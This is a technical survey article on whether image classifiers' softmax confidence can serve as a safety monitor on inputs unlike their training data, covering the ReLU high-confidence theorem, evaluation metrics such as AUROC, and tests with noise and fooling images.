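# Whether a Classifier's Confidence Can Serve as a Monitoring Signal Where It Has No Training Data

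## Confidence monitors and regions without training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output using adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers fit these weights to a large collection of labelled pictures, the training data. The network also outputs a probability for the class it chooses, called its confidence. Many safety schemes use confidence as a monitor, accepting the answer when confidence is high and discarding it when confidence is low. This works only if confidence drops when something is wrong, but networks can output probabilities near 1 for pictures that look nothing like their training data. Some researchers hold that confidence carries no information on such pictures, while others hold that it remains a rough but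 usable signal.

### From pixels to a probability

A picture enters the network as a long list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, each within a fixed range such as 0 to 255. Each layer of the network transforms the list and passes the result on. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the penultimate features; ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, has 512 of them. For every class, the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is a raw score, the logit of that class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With three classes the arithmetic looks like this:

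| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

Confidence, also called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of the three probabilities, here 0.867. Subtracting 10 from every logit, which gives −6, −8 and −10, leaves all three probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Doubling the original logits to 8, 4 and 0 widens the gaps and raises confidence to 0.982.

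A confidence monitor compares this number with a threshold. It accepts "cat" if the threshold is 0.8 but raises an alarm if it is 0.9. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), an alarm cancels the classification. The paper groups monitors by whether they inspect the input picture, the network's inner layers, or its output. Confidence monitors belong to the last group. Engineers usually have to set the threshold using only familiar pictures, since they rarely have examples of unfamiliar ones in advance. Object detectors, which also locate things in a picture, use confidence the same way, but *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and therefore no confidence to check.

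### Activation regions

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, which means their hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each of these units computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units illustrates what an activation region is. Unit A outputs x − 1 where x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, and unit B does the same with y. The lines x = 1 and y = 1 divide the input plane into four pieces: both units on, only A on, only B on, and neither on. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) starts from the same four patterns. If the logit of some class is twice A's output minus B's, it equals 2x − y − 1 where both units are on, 2x − 2 where only A is on, 1 − y where only B is on, and 0 where neither is on. Each piece is an activation region, and within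 it the logit is a single affine function, meaning a constant plus fixed multiples of the inputs.

Real networks have the same structure with far more units and dimensions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that their activation regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. The number of regions is at most 2 to the power of the number of hidden units, a bound that *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses. Because a finite number of regions covers an infinite space, some regions extend forever, and the network applies the same affine function throughout each one. This geometry underlies a theorem by Matthias Hein and colleagues, which *Exactness at Inference* (2026) summarises as showing that ReLU networks give arbitrarily high confidence far from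 the data.

An empty region is an activation region that contains no training pictures. It still has an affine function, because all regions share the same weights, and fitting those weights to pictures in other regions also determines the function in the empty one. Training never corrected that function against a picture inside the region.

### Four things "no training data here" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that the input lies in an empty region, one that contains no training data. This is a very weak condition. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) counted the activation regions that sets of pictures occupy in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In sufficiently large, well-trained networks, almost every training picture had a region to itself.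 A new photograph of an ordinary cat will therefore most likely land in an empty region, and the classifier will usually label it correctly. By contrast, in small networks trained on MNIST, random points shared regions, with an average of more than five in each occupied region. The measurements also suggest that regions away from the data are larger. A familiar test picture can therefore lie in a small empty region and a meaningless one in a large empty region, so the absence of training data is not enough to distinguish them.

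Multiplying every pixel value by a large factor also moves an input away from the training data. A factor of 1,000 raises a white pixel from 255 to 255,000, which no ordinary image file can hold. The theorem by Hein and colleagues concerns inputs of this type. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that checking the pixel range is trivial, and they question whether a digit with magnified brightness should count as unfamiliar, since it still has the shape of a digit.

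Other images, such as random static, are valid because all their pixel values are within range, but they show nothing. Terminology varies. Ferreira and colleagues use "noise" for pictures that a small sensor fault has degraded and "anomalies" for pictures that have lost all meaning, such as fully black ones.

Finally, the picture may be a sharp photograph of something outside the list of classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. Unlike static, a photograph of a frog has eyes, a body outline and a natural background, and a network trained on animals may well have features that respond to these.

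A result about one of these cases may not hold for another. A theorem about ever larger brightness factors implies nothing about a factor of 1. A network might have low confidence on static, which triggers few of its features, but high confidence on the frog. Any claim about regions that literally contain no training data must also cover the ordinary cat photograph, where an engineer would want high confidence.

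### Three questions for a monitor

An engineer may want a monitor to check whether the classifier's label is right. Guérin and colleagues define the perfect monitor for this purpose as one that outputs 0 when the classifier's label matches the true label and 1 otherwise. The inputs that should raise an alarm therefore depend on the particular classifier.

The engineer may instead want to know whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. A perfect monitor for this outputs 1 for every OOD input, whether or not the classifier's answer is right. The two aims conflict in practice. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened CIFAR-10 pictures and found that a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If the pictures at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect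 OOD monitor rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one. It also accepts every error on ordinary pictures. There is also no obvious brightness factor at which pictures become OOD. The relation between being OOD and being misclassified is simple only for inputs from unknown classes, because every label the classifier can output for them is wrong.

OOD inputs also differ in how much they resemble the class that the network chose. A pencil drawing of a cat is OOD for a network trained on photographs, but the label "cat" is right. A dog is OOD for a classifier of cats and trucks and will get a wrong label, though it looks somewhat like a cat. Static resembles nothing, but some class still has to score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check for aircraft, which discards a prediction when the network's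 internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on. An image can look valid and get a confident output without those features. The paper calls this condition "out-of-model-scope", a term that Guérin and colleagues use simply for errors.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence thresholds monitor model failure and should not count as out-of-distribution monitors. An odd output can come from an odd input or from the model misreading a normal one, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

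Softmax is best suited to judging which label is correct, because it only compares the trained classes with each other. The training score depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class of each training picture, so nothing in it pushes confidence down on other inputs, such as frogs or static. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of the trained classes must add up to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, even though the airplane looks like neither.

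Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped a monitor. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for which a trained network gave confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified one correctly but ranked the true class of the other 27th. A score that keeps the overall level of the logits (the logarithm of the sum in softmax's denominator) was 32.49 for the correctly classified picture and 14.08 for the other. Both pictures were hand-picked and belong to known classes, so they illustrate the loss of information but don't measure how often it matters.

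All this shows that nobody designed confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, but confidence may still do so by accident, and we need measurements to find out whether it does.

### Uninformative, misleading, and how to measure either

A classifier's confidence is uninformative about whether a picture resembles a trained class if it has the same distribution among pictures that do and pictures that do not. Each confidence value is then as likely in one group as in the other, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and observing the confidence does not change the probability that the picture resembles a trained class. For example, if one picture in a hundred resembles no trained class, the chance that the current picture is one of those is still one in a hundred after a confidence of 0.99.

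Confidence can therefore still be informative even when it is high on unfamiliar pictures. If familiar pictures mostly score above 0.999 and static mostly scores around 0.95, a threshold of 0.99 separates them well. In practice, rounding can erase this difference. Pearce and colleagues describe cases where the softmax output is exactly 1.00000 for many pictures, both familiar and unfamiliar, so they can no longer be ranked. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends computing softmax with 64-bit numbers or rescaling the logits first.

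The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture. Suppose four familiar pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and four OOD pictures have 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The familiar picture has the higher confidence in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD pictures tend to score higher than familiar ones, so a monitor that accepts high-confidence pictures favours the OOD ones.

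An uninformative score always has an AUROC of 0.5, but a score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be informative. Suppose every familiar picture scores 0.9, half the OOD pictures score 0.999 and the other half score 0.4. The AUROC is 0.5, yet a monitor with two thresholds can separate the groups perfectly, which a monitor with a single threshold cannot do.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD pictures that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%. The example above has only four familiar pictures, so the closest the monitor can get to 95% is to accept all four. The threshold is then 0.70, and two of the four OOD pictures pass.

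Li and colleagues found a case that nearly meets the exact definition of uninformative. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on pictures from the "Striped" category of a texture collection. Confidence and related measures separated these pictures from ImageNet pictures about as well as chance, and the distributions of uncertainty in the two groups were indistinguishable. This result covers only one category, which they chose to illustrate a failure.

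### The strong claim and the opposing view

Many researchers think a classifier's confidence is uninformative away from its training data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues collect statements of this view in an appendix to their work on conformal classification, a technique that outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Hein and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the softmax output cannot identify inputs far from the training data as out-of-distribution. Also in 2019, Terrance Boult and colleagues wrote that a classifier will mislabel an unknown input with high confidence if it is far from any known data. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues wrote in 2020 that softmax reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that arises when classes overlap, as with a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. In 2021, Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues called softmax entropy, a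 measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, "inherently inappropriate" for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of relevant training data.

These statements differ in strength. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' claim that confidence is unreliable is compatible with an AUROC of 0.8. Boult and colleagues describe errors with high confidence, which could make the score uninformative or even misleading, depending on the scores that familiar pictures receive.

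Pearce and colleagues compiled most of the collection in order to disagree with it. They argue that if confidence had no access to epistemic uncertainty, it should detect OOD pictures with an AUROC no better than 50%, whereas published results range from about 75% to 99%. They conclude that confidence partially captures this uncertainty, and that researchers should stop treating the ability as something a network either has or lacks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* lends some support to using confidence to judge whether a label is right, because none of the prevalent methods it tested beat a softmax baseline across a range of realistic sources of failure. Li and colleagues think the whole approach answers the wrong question, but they grant that MSP remains highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

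The dispute is partly about which inputs people have in mind. Hein and colleagues mean inputs scaled without limit. Pearce and colleagues mean unrelated image collections with pixels in the normal range, excluding pictures designed to fool the network. Mukhoti and colleagues used training data full of deliberately ambiguous digits, for which low confidence is the correct output, so low confidence is no longer specific to unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues point out that softmax confidence still separated these digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 84%. Confidence therefore carries some information for this pair of collections, but in about one in six pairings of a digit with a clothing picture, the clothing picture gets the higher confidence.

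## Proofs about ReLU networks far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1. The short proof relies on the network being affine on each activation region, and on the regions being convex and finite in number.

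### The affine function of a region

Write the weights of a layer as a table W and its constants as a list b. Within one activation region the same units are on for every input, so ReLU amounts to multiplying each unit by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. Write S for the table that does this. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

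f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ and a = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃.

Here f(x) is the list of logits. V has one row per class and one column per input number, and each entry is how much that class's logit rises when that input number rises by one. The list a holds one constant offset per class. Deeper networks only add more factors. Hein and colleagues note that the same form holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, average pooling and max pooling, the usual parts of an image classifier. Batch normalisation, another common part, is also affine because it rescales by constants after training.

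Neighbouring regions differ in S but share every W and b.

The earlier example had two hidden units, A (which outputs x − 1 when on) and B (which outputs y − 1 when on). Let the cat logit be twice A's output minus B's, as before, and let a second logit, for dog, be the sum of the two outputs. The four regions then have these functions:

| Units on | Cat logit | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2x − y − 1 | x + y − 2 |
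| A only | 2x − 2 | x − 1 |
| B only | 1 − y | y − 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

### Following a ray outwards

For any input x, the product αx moves along a straight line away from the origin (the all-zero input) as the scale α grows. Hein and colleagues first prove that this line eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a line that leaves a region can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

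In the last region, the logit of class k is α times a fixed number plus the offset of that class. The fixed number is row k of V multiplied by x, entry by entry, and summed. Call it the slope of class k along the ray. The gap between the class with the highest slope and any other class grows in proportion to α, while the offsets stay the same. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's term gives

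confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap₁) + e^(−gap₂) + …),

with one gap for each losing class. As every gap grows without limit, every term after the first 1 shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region. The small network above violates this condition where neither unit is on. Both rows of V are zero there, so confidence stays at exactly 0.5 as x and y become more negative. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant, as it is here, and a violation in one region would invalidate the result only for that region. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) restate the theorem with a milder requirement, that a single class has the highest slope. Two classes with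 lower slopes can share a row without affecting the limit.

Even when the rows differ, the highest slopes can tie along particular directions. In the small network, this happens along the direction where x is twice y. At the point (2t, t), with t above 1, the cat logit is 3t − 1 and the dog logit is 3t − 2. The gap stays at 1 and the confidence at 0.73, however large t becomes. Any small change in direction breaks the tie, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

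Inputs close to such a direction can also have low confidence far from the training data. With both units on, the gap between the cat and dog logits is x − 2y + 1, so the confidence is below 0.9 only inside a strip about 2 units wide along the line where the logits are equal. The strip's width stays constant, so the share of directions that fall in it shrinks with distance. A distant input therefore gets low confidence only if it lies near a boundary between two classes.

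### A numerical example

Suppose the slopes of three classes along some ray are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01 per unit of scale, and all offsets are zero. At scale α, the gaps between the top class and the other two are then 0.04α and 0.09α.

| Scale α | Gap to second class | Gap to third class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 8 | 18 | 0.9997 |

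At scale 1 the network's confidence is close to 0.33, the value it would have if it gave all three classes equal probability. The picture's content and the ranking of the classes stay the same from the first row to the last.

The distance at which confidence becomes high depends on the smallest gap in slopes. In this example, confidence reaches 0.999 at a scale of about 173. If the second slope were 0.099 instead of 0.06, confidence would reach 0.999 at a scale of about 6,900. The theorem guarantees that some scale is large enough, but it doesn't give a figure that holds for every network.

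Offsets can also delay the rise in confidence or temporarily reverse it. If the second class is given an offset of 3 and nothing else changes, the network chooses that class at scale 1 with a confidence of 0.91. At scale 75 the first two classes tie and confidence drops to 0.50, and at scale 200 the first class wins with 0.99. As the scale increases, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the input, then reject it, then accept it again under a different label.

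### Consequences for a monitor

If a photograph of a cat and a picture of static are multiplied by the same factor, the classifier's confidence on both approaches 1 as the factor grows. The same happens with almost any other input, so confidence cannot separate inputs that resemble a trained class from those that do not. It therefore meets the definition of an uninformative score. Vernekar and colleagues add that softmax entropy has the same defect, because it tends to zero whenever confidence tends to 1.

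Confidence does worse at separating distant inputs from ordinary ones. An ordinary test picture has confidence below 1, perhaps 0.998, and on almost every ray, inputs beyond some scale score higher. The AUROC for this comparison therefore tends to 0 as the scale grows, because the monitor ranks distant inputs above ordinary ones. An engineer could in principle reject inputs with suspiciously high confidence, but rounding soon makes this harder. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax returns exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, which happens in the numerical example at a scale of about 425.

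In the limit, the label with the highest slope wins, and the slopes come from weights that training fitted to pictures elsewhere. The label can still be correct. Consider a ReLU network whose constants b are all zero. Doubling its input doubles every logit, so the ranking of the classes never changes along a ray. If this network correctly labels a handwritten 3, it will label the 3 correctly at every brightness, with confidence that rises with brightness. As Pearce and colleagues point out, a magnified digit keeps its shape, so near-certainty on the brightened 3 is not a problem for an engineer who only wants to catch wrong labels. But the same network also assigns a label to static, and its confidence in that label rises in the same way as the static gets brighter.

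A ReLU network can extend a function beyond its training data with essentially no error. *Exactness at Inference* gives the example of a network that learns the absolute value of a number from examples on both sides of zero. The true function consists of two straight pieces, so the network's outermost linear regions continue it correctly. The theorem by Hein and colleagues therefore shows that confidence can fail as a warning signal far from the data, but whether the prediction is also wrong depends on the input and the task.

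### Temperature, reject thresholds and radial basis functions

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides all logits by one number T before softmax, with T usually above 1. This also divides the slopes by T, so the confidence still tends to 1, but the input must be scaled T times as far. With T = 10, the confidence in the numerical example reaches 0.9997 at a scale of 2,000 instead of 200. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such processing of the output can detect these inputs.

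A reject threshold, which makes the classifier abstain below some confidence, fails because confidence on the distant input eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Scores that keep the overall level of the logits can also fail. In the numerical example, the logarithm of softmax's denominator rises from about 1.2 at scale 1 to 20 at scale 200, so by this score the distant input looks more familiar than the original. The score would fall with distance only if all the logits' slopes were negative.

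Unlike a reject threshold, a reject class is an extra class with its own logit, trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Vernekar and colleagues point out that if this class had the highest slope in every unbounded region, the theorem would help the monitor, because far from the training data the classifier would be nearly certain that an input is unfamiliar. They have no proof that training produces such slopes.

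Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. An RBF network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training picture. A bump's height is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to that training picture and γ sets how quickly the bump fades. Far from every training picture, the bumps are all close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives every class about the same probability.

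The bound is explicit. Let r be the distance to the nearest training picture and K the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the bumps, and let A be the largest such total. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, any input at least 2.64 units from all training pictures has probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising A to 1,000 only moves the distance to 3.04.

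This guarantee depends on distance to the data, which the logits of a ReLU network do not measure. It also has a drawback, since an RBF network gives equally low confidence on the brightened 3, which a ReLU network might classify correctly. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

### One extreme feature, other measures and ensembles

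Scaling every feature by the same factor is an artificial way for data to go wrong. In medical records, a single measurement might be far outside its usual range while the others are normal. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let one feature grow without limit and hold the rest fixed. The input still moves along a straight line, so it ends up in one unbounded region. If, in this region, the column of V for that feature has no zeros and no two equal entries, confidence tends to 1.

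An engineer may also average the probabilities from several networks, either by training an ensemble of separate networks or by running one network many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). For this setting, Ulmer and Cinà study confidence, softmax entropy, the variance of the probabilities across networks, and mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. Their main theorem is that all four measures approach fixed values as the feature grows.

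The theorem assumes that V contains no zeros in the last region of each network, which sends every logit to plus or minus infinity. This assumption is too weak to support Ulmer and Cinà's further conclusion that the measures stop responding to small changes in any feature. For example, if two logits are x + 2y and x + 3y, no coefficient is zero, but the gap between the logits stays at y as x grows, so confidence still depends on y. Requiring the entries in the column to differ would rule this case out, but Ulmer and Cinà require this only in their result that confidence tends to 1.

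Confidence can also settle at a low value. If five networks each become certain far from the data, three of "cat" and two of "dog", their averaged probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 raises an alarm. If all five predict "cat", the average approaches 1 and the monitor raises no alarm. An ensemble's confidence can therefore remain useful at any distance from the data if its members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish how often they do.

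Ulmer and Cinà's plots are consistent with this. They trained small networks on 500 points forming two interlocking crescents in a plane, and found wide regions of constant certainty stretching away from the data, except along the decision boundaries. About 6.3% of the points they plotted for a single network had a zero in V, all in one corner region. Such regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training method encourages the members to differ.

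In an image, a single extreme feature would be a pixel value far outside the valid range, which a simple check would catch. The result matters more where inputs have no natural limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. A patient with scans from 2005 to 2008 may return in 2025, a valid date but one far later than any scan the model has for them.

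Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to the case where only some of the inputs grow. The fixed inputs add a constant to each first-layer unit, so they can be treated as part of b and the original theorem applied to the rest. Hoffmann and Klein keep the condition that the full rows of V differ, but the argument needs the rows to differ in their coefficients for the growing inputs. For example, the logits x + 2y and x + 3y have different rows, but if only x grows, the difference between them stays fixed at y. They report that their models approach the limiting behaviour only a few years beyond a patient's history, so the limit matters in practice for this application.

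### Limited pixel values and gaps between training pictures

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. Pixel values are usually divided by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and an image that already contains a white pixel cannot be scaled up without becoming invalid. If such an image had the slopes in the numerical example, its confidence would stay at 0.35.

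This objection removes the guarantee of high confidence but doesn't guarantee low confidence. If the three slopes were 10, 6 and 1, the picture would have a confidence of 0.98 at scale 1. Vernekar and colleagues observe that high confidence on a valid input far from the data only requires one logit to be sufficiently larger than the others. Logits also have some room to separate within the space of valid pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so opposite corners of that space are about 55 units apart. A logit gap that grew by 0.1 per unit along the whole diagonal would grow by 5.5, enough to take two tied classes to a confidence of 0.996. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained networks have such slopes, and Hein and colleagues did test scaled noise, including versions they forced back into the valid range.

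The theorem also does not cover empty regions between training pictures. These regions can be bounded, in which case a ray eventually leaves them and no logit gap can grow without limit inside. The logits are also continuous, so neighbouring regions have the same logits along their shared border. Suppose the gap between two classes is 7 at the edge of a small empty region and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Within 2 units of that edge, the gap stays between 6.8 and 7.2, and the two-class confidence stays near 0.999. The classifier can therefore still be highly confident about an ordinary cat photograph that falls in such a region.

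On any path from a picture the network labels "cat" to one it labels "dog", the most probable class must change somewhere. Because the network's output is continuous, two classes tie for the highest probability at that point, so confidence there is at most 0.5. On a path between two pictures labelled "cat", confidence need not dip, even if the path crosses a wide area with no training data. Low confidence therefore marks a boundary between classes, and it coincides with missing data only when the boundary passes through an area without training data.

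### Smooth activations and normalisation layers

Many current image classifiers are not ReLU networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the six networks it evaluates, only ResNet101 is piecewise linear throughout. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use an activation called GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use a similar one called SiLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth ones. GELU and SiLU both look like a ReLU with its corner rounded off. Networks that use them have no activation regions, so the proof by Hein and colleagues does not cover these networks, and Ulmer and Cinà left the extension to GELU as an open question.

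Later work suggests that rounding ReLU's corner changes little far from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that both activations approach ReLU when their inputs grow large. *Exactness at Inference* tests whole networks on a simple regression task, learning to square numbers from examples between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but 14 of 15 trained GELU networks kept growing in both directions because they contained units facing each way. One network with 64 hidden units grew along nearly straight lines, reaching about 1,100 at 200 and about 1,180 at −200, where the true value is 40,000.

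The theorem extends to GELU and SiLU networks made only of weighted sums and activations. The output of a GELU unit never differs from that of a ReLU unit by more than about 0.17, or about 0.28 for SiLU. Later layers can enlarge this difference, but only by a factor that depends on the weights and not on the input. A GELU network's logits therefore stay within a constant of those of the ReLU network with the same weights. Since the ReLU network's logit gaps grow without limit, so do the GELU network's, and its confidence tends to 1 under the same condition on the slopes. The argument does not apply to networks with sigmoid hidden units, because those units' outputs lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the logits bounded. Vernekar and colleagues found fewer confident predictions far from the data with sigmoid units than with ReLU, but still found some.

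Layer normalisation, which transformers such as ViT use, makes a larger difference. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the input by a large α multiplies both the values and their standard deviation by nearly α, so the factor cancels. If all the information in a network passes through such a layer, the logits approach finite values as α grows. Confidence then approaches a limit below 1 that can differ between directions, so the argument that all distant inputs become indistinguishable no longer holds.

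Ziomek and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised case: infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, with outputs averaged over the random starting weights. If the network has at least one layer normalisation, the expected output stays below a finite bound for every input. Without any, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments with two hidden layers of 128 units, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it soon levelled off. The bound depends on how training proceeds. They also show that, among weight settings that fit the training data equally well, some produce arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

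These results are about regression. For a classifier, a bound on the logits is a weak guarantee, because a gap of 10 between two logits already gives a confidence of 0.99995, which would pass almost any threshold.

*Exactness at Inference* describes evidence of the opposite tendency, from experiments by Katie Kang and colleagues with convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the model ignored its input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability, so confidence falls. This is compatible with the theorem, because a network's confidence can fall over the whole range of valid pictures and still tend to 1 far outside it.

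## Tests on noise and other artificial images

The theorem about scaled inputs gives no guarantee for images with valid pixel values, so researchers have also tested trained networks on abstract patterns, static and other meaningless pictures. The conclusions a test supports depend on how the researchers obtained the pictures. A single meaningless picture that a network classifies with 99.99% confidence proves that such pictures exist. A search, which repeatedly alters a picture and keeps the changes that raise confidence, measures how much effort it takes to find one. Estimating the share of meaningless pictures that get high confidence requires a random sample.

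If a classifier assigned confidence above 0.99 to one static image in a billion, a monitor with that threshold would almost never accept static from a broken camera, but an attacker might still find an image that passes. The share of random images that pass depends on how researchers generate them, since coarse blotches and fine static can affect a network differently.

### Gaussian noise in 2014

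Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran an early test on random noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave 10,000 noise inputs to several classifiers trained on MNIST, drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ideally, a classifier gives all classes similar probabilities when the input is meaningless, so they counted an error whenever any class got a probability above 0.5. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 inputs of the same type.

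| Classifier | Inputs with a class above 0.5 | Mean confidence on those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent class probabilities, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several affine functions, so a maxout network is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and applies softmax to one affine function per class, so its errors show that the problem does not require a deep network. The RBF network made no errors, as expected, since its logits shrink with distance from the training data.

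These inputs were not valid images. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, and only about 34% of draws from this normal distribution fall in that range. Half of the values are negative, which would mean darker than black. The inputs also lie about 28 units from the all-zero input, compared with about 16 for static whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple range check would reject practically all of these inputs.

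Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts will almost always process a randomly selected input incorrectly. Their data support this for Gaussian inputs, but they did not compare confidence on noise with confidence on real digits, so the results do not show how well a monitor would separate noise from digits.

The false positives were spread very unevenly across the classes. The MNIST maxout network labelled 45.3% of them as 5 and none as 8, while the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes. Yet a single search step from random noise produced a confident "airplane" 24.7% of the time, and the average success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%. Testing on random noise alone would have missed the airplane errors.

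### Fooling images from 2014 to 2025

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for "fooling images", which are unrecognisable images that a network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. One version of the search changed pixels independently and produced images like static. The other used small formulas to draw whole pictures, which were often symmetrical or had repeated shapes. Both versions kept pixel values within the valid range. Against a network trained on MNIST, both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds.

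The results on ImageNet were more mixed. For AlexNet, a network from 2012, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% on the noise-like images, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. On the patterned images the median was 88.11%, about the same as on natural photographs, so a confidence monitor would have had trouble telling the two apart.

Many of the patterned images shared some features with their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only needs to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not a complete object. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated feature slightly lowered the confidence. High confidence on these images reflected a resemblance only between parts of the image and parts of the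 object.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) proposes that a robust network facing such a search should either keep its confidence low or become confident only once the altered noise resembles the class. The networks it tested did neither. For each of three CIFAR-10 networks, a search starting from noise found images for all ten classes that the network classified with 100% confidence, though they still showed nothing recognisable.

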